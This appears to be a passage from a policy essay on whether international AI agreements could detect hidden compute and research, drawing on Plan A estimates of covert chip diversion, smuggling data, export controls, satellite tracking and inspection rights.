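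Some proposed rules would cover clusters far too small to detect from outside. Of the eight proposals that *How to Catch a GPU* compares, one would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and monitor any cluster with more than the equivalent of 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s draw about as much power as a few electric ovens. Two other proposals would set the ban at 10<sup>27</sup> operations, a thousand times higher, and require licences for smaller runs.

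A rule for 16 chips could work only if governments tracked the chips themselves. The paper divides this into three tasks: watching the chips in known facilities, following new ones from the factory, and finding those already sold. According to the paper, the first two should remain feasible as the limits fall, because inspectors start with a chip they know about. Finding chips already sold would be the first task to fail. But if governments began tracking every new chip, the unknown stock would stop growing. The roughly one million chips that analysts might be unable to trace are about 5% of the present total, and would be 0.5% of a world stock ten times as large.

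### The Plan A estimate

The most specific estimate of how much a government could hide comes from *AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters. Under the course it recommends, Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI development, make all AI research public and delay superintelligence until 2040. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* summarises the checks: the two countries jointly control the supply of chips, know where existing concentrations of chips are, and audit every data centre.

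A supplement on covert projects estimates that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute by the start of the deal without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The forecasters put an 80% chance on the true figure falling within this range.

The estimate assumes that the United States carries out the policies competently, that China runs its diversion competently, and that China begins one year before the deal. An earlier start or careless American enforcement would presumably increase the share. Because the estimate counts only "unambiguous" detection, American officials might strongly suspect a diversion that still counts as unnoticed. Nobody has tried these policies, so the forecast depends heavily on the forecasters' judgement.

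Even a small share would be a lot of hardware, because the scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029. The range corresponds to 200,000 to 2.8 million, with a median of about 1.5 million, before allowing for the chance that someone later finds the chips in use. In one branch of the scenario, the hidden project has 500,000. Any of these would be far larger than the 10,000 that satellites can usually find today. Under Plan A, a large hidden project could therefore still exist, but the declared projects would be very much larger.

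Current smuggling offers a rough comparison. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median is roughly 3% of the world total of 20.2 million, and the low end is about 1.4%, which is the top of the Plan A range. Plan A therefore assumes controls several times tighter than today's. This may be reasonable, since smugglers now face no worldwide system of tracking and inspection, but it is a major assumption behind the Plan A estimate.

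Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents of smuggled chips, a little under half of the median estimate. But much of that evidence concerns chips that had already arrived, which prosecutors cannot easily recover.

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that Plan A assumes the political change it depends on. Declarations would have to cover about 99% of compute, and some of the main inspection tools do not yet exist. The forecasters individually give Plan A a 3% to 15% chance of happening, and think an agreement would have about a 48% chance of collapsing or being seriously weakened within ten years. They also expect to become confident over time that no hidden project exists, partly through better lie detectors. Scher is more cautious about lie detectors, noting that scientists have not established that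 polygraphs are reliable for screening staff, although the CIA requires them for all of its own.

### Research on eight chips

Finding hardware is also easier than finding research. Scher thinks AI research is harder to detect than past weapons programmes, and cites a study of the algorithmic innovations behind the large language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Around half of the innovations needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop, or roughly 10<sup>21</sup> operations in total. At the speed assumed in the table, eight chips would perform that many operations in less than four days and would cost about $320,000. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every such cluster.

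Even the bottom of the Plan A range, 200,000 H100-equivalents, would be enough for 25,000 clusters of eight H100-equivalents each. A government could therefore keep its promise about hardware almost perfectly and still break a promise about research. A university group could also do research that breaks the promise without its government knowing.

Scher's 28 proposed mechanisms therefore rely much less on satellites. They include interviews, search warrants, sting operations, auditors stationed inside AI companies, and software that reviews research code for banned work. The auditors would resemble the resident inspectors that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Investigators can also read what researchers publish, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with scientific papers. That will catch people who see nothing wrong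 in their work, like the Chinese military researchers who published their use of Llama.

A ban would also deter most researchers without anyone having to catch them. Scher expects total effort on frontier research to fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, and calls the figure speculative. But those who continued would include researchers with government backing. AI systems may also come to do most of the research, which would leave fewer people who might confide in a colleague or seek asylum.

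### Is it enough to catch the largest projects?

Supporters of compute monitoring accept that it will miss small projects but argue that these matter less. In the AI 2040 scenario, about half of the world's compute in 2029 goes into AI research. A hidden project with 500,000 H100-equivalents would have about a two-hundredth of the compute of the declared projects, so the forecasters expect it to progress slowly. If the main danger comes from the most capable general-purpose models, rules that catch only large projects would still cover most of it.

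Much weaponisable AI needs so little compute that there is no unusual building to find. This is true of the toxic-molecule experiment, the drones in Ukraine and the hypothetical security company.

Even the most capable models may not always need large clusters. One commenter in an online discussion of *AI 2040* argued that if researchers can communicate freely, someone may discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI without a giant cluster. Plan A might make this worse in one respect, because any hidden project would learn of every published discovery under its transparency rules. The forecasters recognise this problem, and want to limit progress in algorithms and have declared projects improve mainly by using more compute, which a hidden project cannot copy.

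Scher also replies that small experiments are often inconclusive. People in the industry report that many ideas work well at small scale but poorly at large scale, and that the benefit of several of the most important innovations depends on the size of the training run. Researchers who want to know whether an idea will improve a frontier model eventually have to test it on a cluster big enough to attract attention. Small-scale research may therefore be impossible to detect but of limited use to a secret project, at least until it expands.

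Using ordinary hardware to avoid the rules is also difficult. Astral Codex Ten says that hundreds of small chips are a poor substitute for one H100, because they have too little memory and lose too much time passing data to one another. The blog's writer helped with Plan A and has an interest in defending it, but the point about memory and delay is widely accepted. However, *How to Catch a GPU* predicts that training methods that work over slow connections will erode the H100's advantage. It also predicts that better algorithms will reduce the compute that dangerous capabilities require, so regulators would have to keep lowering their limits, bringing them closer to the size at which a data centre is too small to detect.

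These replies are fairly convincing for large general-purpose models today, but they barely apply to narrow systems. A program that designs poisons does not need testing at a larger scale, and a targeting model has to be small enough to fit in a drone. Detecting such systems depends on the other steps needed to harm someone, such as ordering chemicals or buying weapons, and on people who know about the work. Compute monitoring would not find these cases, but it could leave investigators more time for them.

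### What exists at the end of 2026

American export controls are the closest thing to a working system for tracking AI chips. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced chips to China since October 2022, and exporters need a licence for many of them. The controls were meant to keep chips away from China and create records only as a by-product. They produce few records of chips that stay in America or go to friendly countries without a licence. After approving a sale, a licensing office generally cannot check whether the chips are still where the buyer promised to put them a year later.

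Renting was a larger gap, because a Chinese company could use advanced chips in a foreign data centre without importing any. Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much of this went on. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that Chinese companies could be using between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. Even the lower figure is about as large as the median estimate for smuggling. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* finds that estimates of China's own stock also vary widely, and argues that cloud companies should have to verify their customers' identities.

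A new American rule partly closes this gap. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The paperwork is probably the useful part for detection, because a data centre's operator has to identify its large customers before anyone can tell the government about them. However, the rule is about China and would not reveal a private group elsewhere that rented chips to build a weapon. It also depends on operators knowing their customers, and Microsoft's experience with Unit 8200 suggests that operators do not always ask about them.

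Epoch AI uses satellite images to track data centres independently of any government. It identifies possible sites from news reports and other public sources, then confirms the details with building permits, company documents and the images. Anyone can check the results, unlike those in an intelligence report that officials cannot publish. But permits and company announcements are most plentiful where owners want publicity or the law requires disclosure, so the method would find less in a country where neither is published. It also gives no one the right to enter a site.

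Intelligence services presumably know more, but how much is secret. IFP, an American think tank, wants them to improve how they collect and analyse information about foreign AI development. It also wants the government to speed up work on verification technology, so the tools are ready if countries ever agree to use them.

### What an agreement would require

To enforce an agreement, governments would first have to declare what chips they have and where they keep them. Satellites and sales records would then mainly help check those declarations, as with nuclear material. This is much easier than searching the whole world without a list. Chip factories would have to report their output, and buyers would have to account for later transfers.

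Inspectors would also need a right to enter undeclared sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member may not refuse a short-notice inspection that another member requests, even at an undeclared site, but nobody has requested one in almost thirty years. A government that makes such a request publicly accuses another and looks foolish if the inspectors find nothing. It may also worry about being inspected in return. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve searches for AI work. That might make a request feel less like an accusation, but inspectors would still depend on the host to let them in.

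Companies and armies would want to keep their secrets, but an inspector who checks that a cluster is not training a forbidden model may also learn how its owner trains permitted ones. Wasil and colleagues note that inspections raise privacy and sovereignty concerns, and that some methods that depend on special hardware still need research. Governments that distrust each other would also have to trust the measuring equipment, and neither side would want the other to build it alone.

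The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that workable approaches to verification exist, and that spending on them now could reduce their cost and security risks. But it predicts severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons. A data centre stays in one place, and its owner can keep running it while inspectors watch the meters. To check the software in an armed drone, inspectors would have to examine the weapon itself, which few armies would allow during a war.

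If an inspection found a violation, governments would still have to decide what to do about it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, argues that the plan explains in detail how governments would make compute visible but includes no procedure for deciding what happens next. Plan A does include a threat, called mutually assured compute destruction, under which each side remains able to destroy the other's data centres. That might deter an open breach, but it is a drastic response to an ambiguous one. If satellite images showed cooling towers at an undeclared site and the host country insisted that it was a cryptocurrency mine, bombing it would be absurd. The agreement would have to specify how soon the host must admit inspectors, who decides what a refusal means, and what the host loses by refusing.
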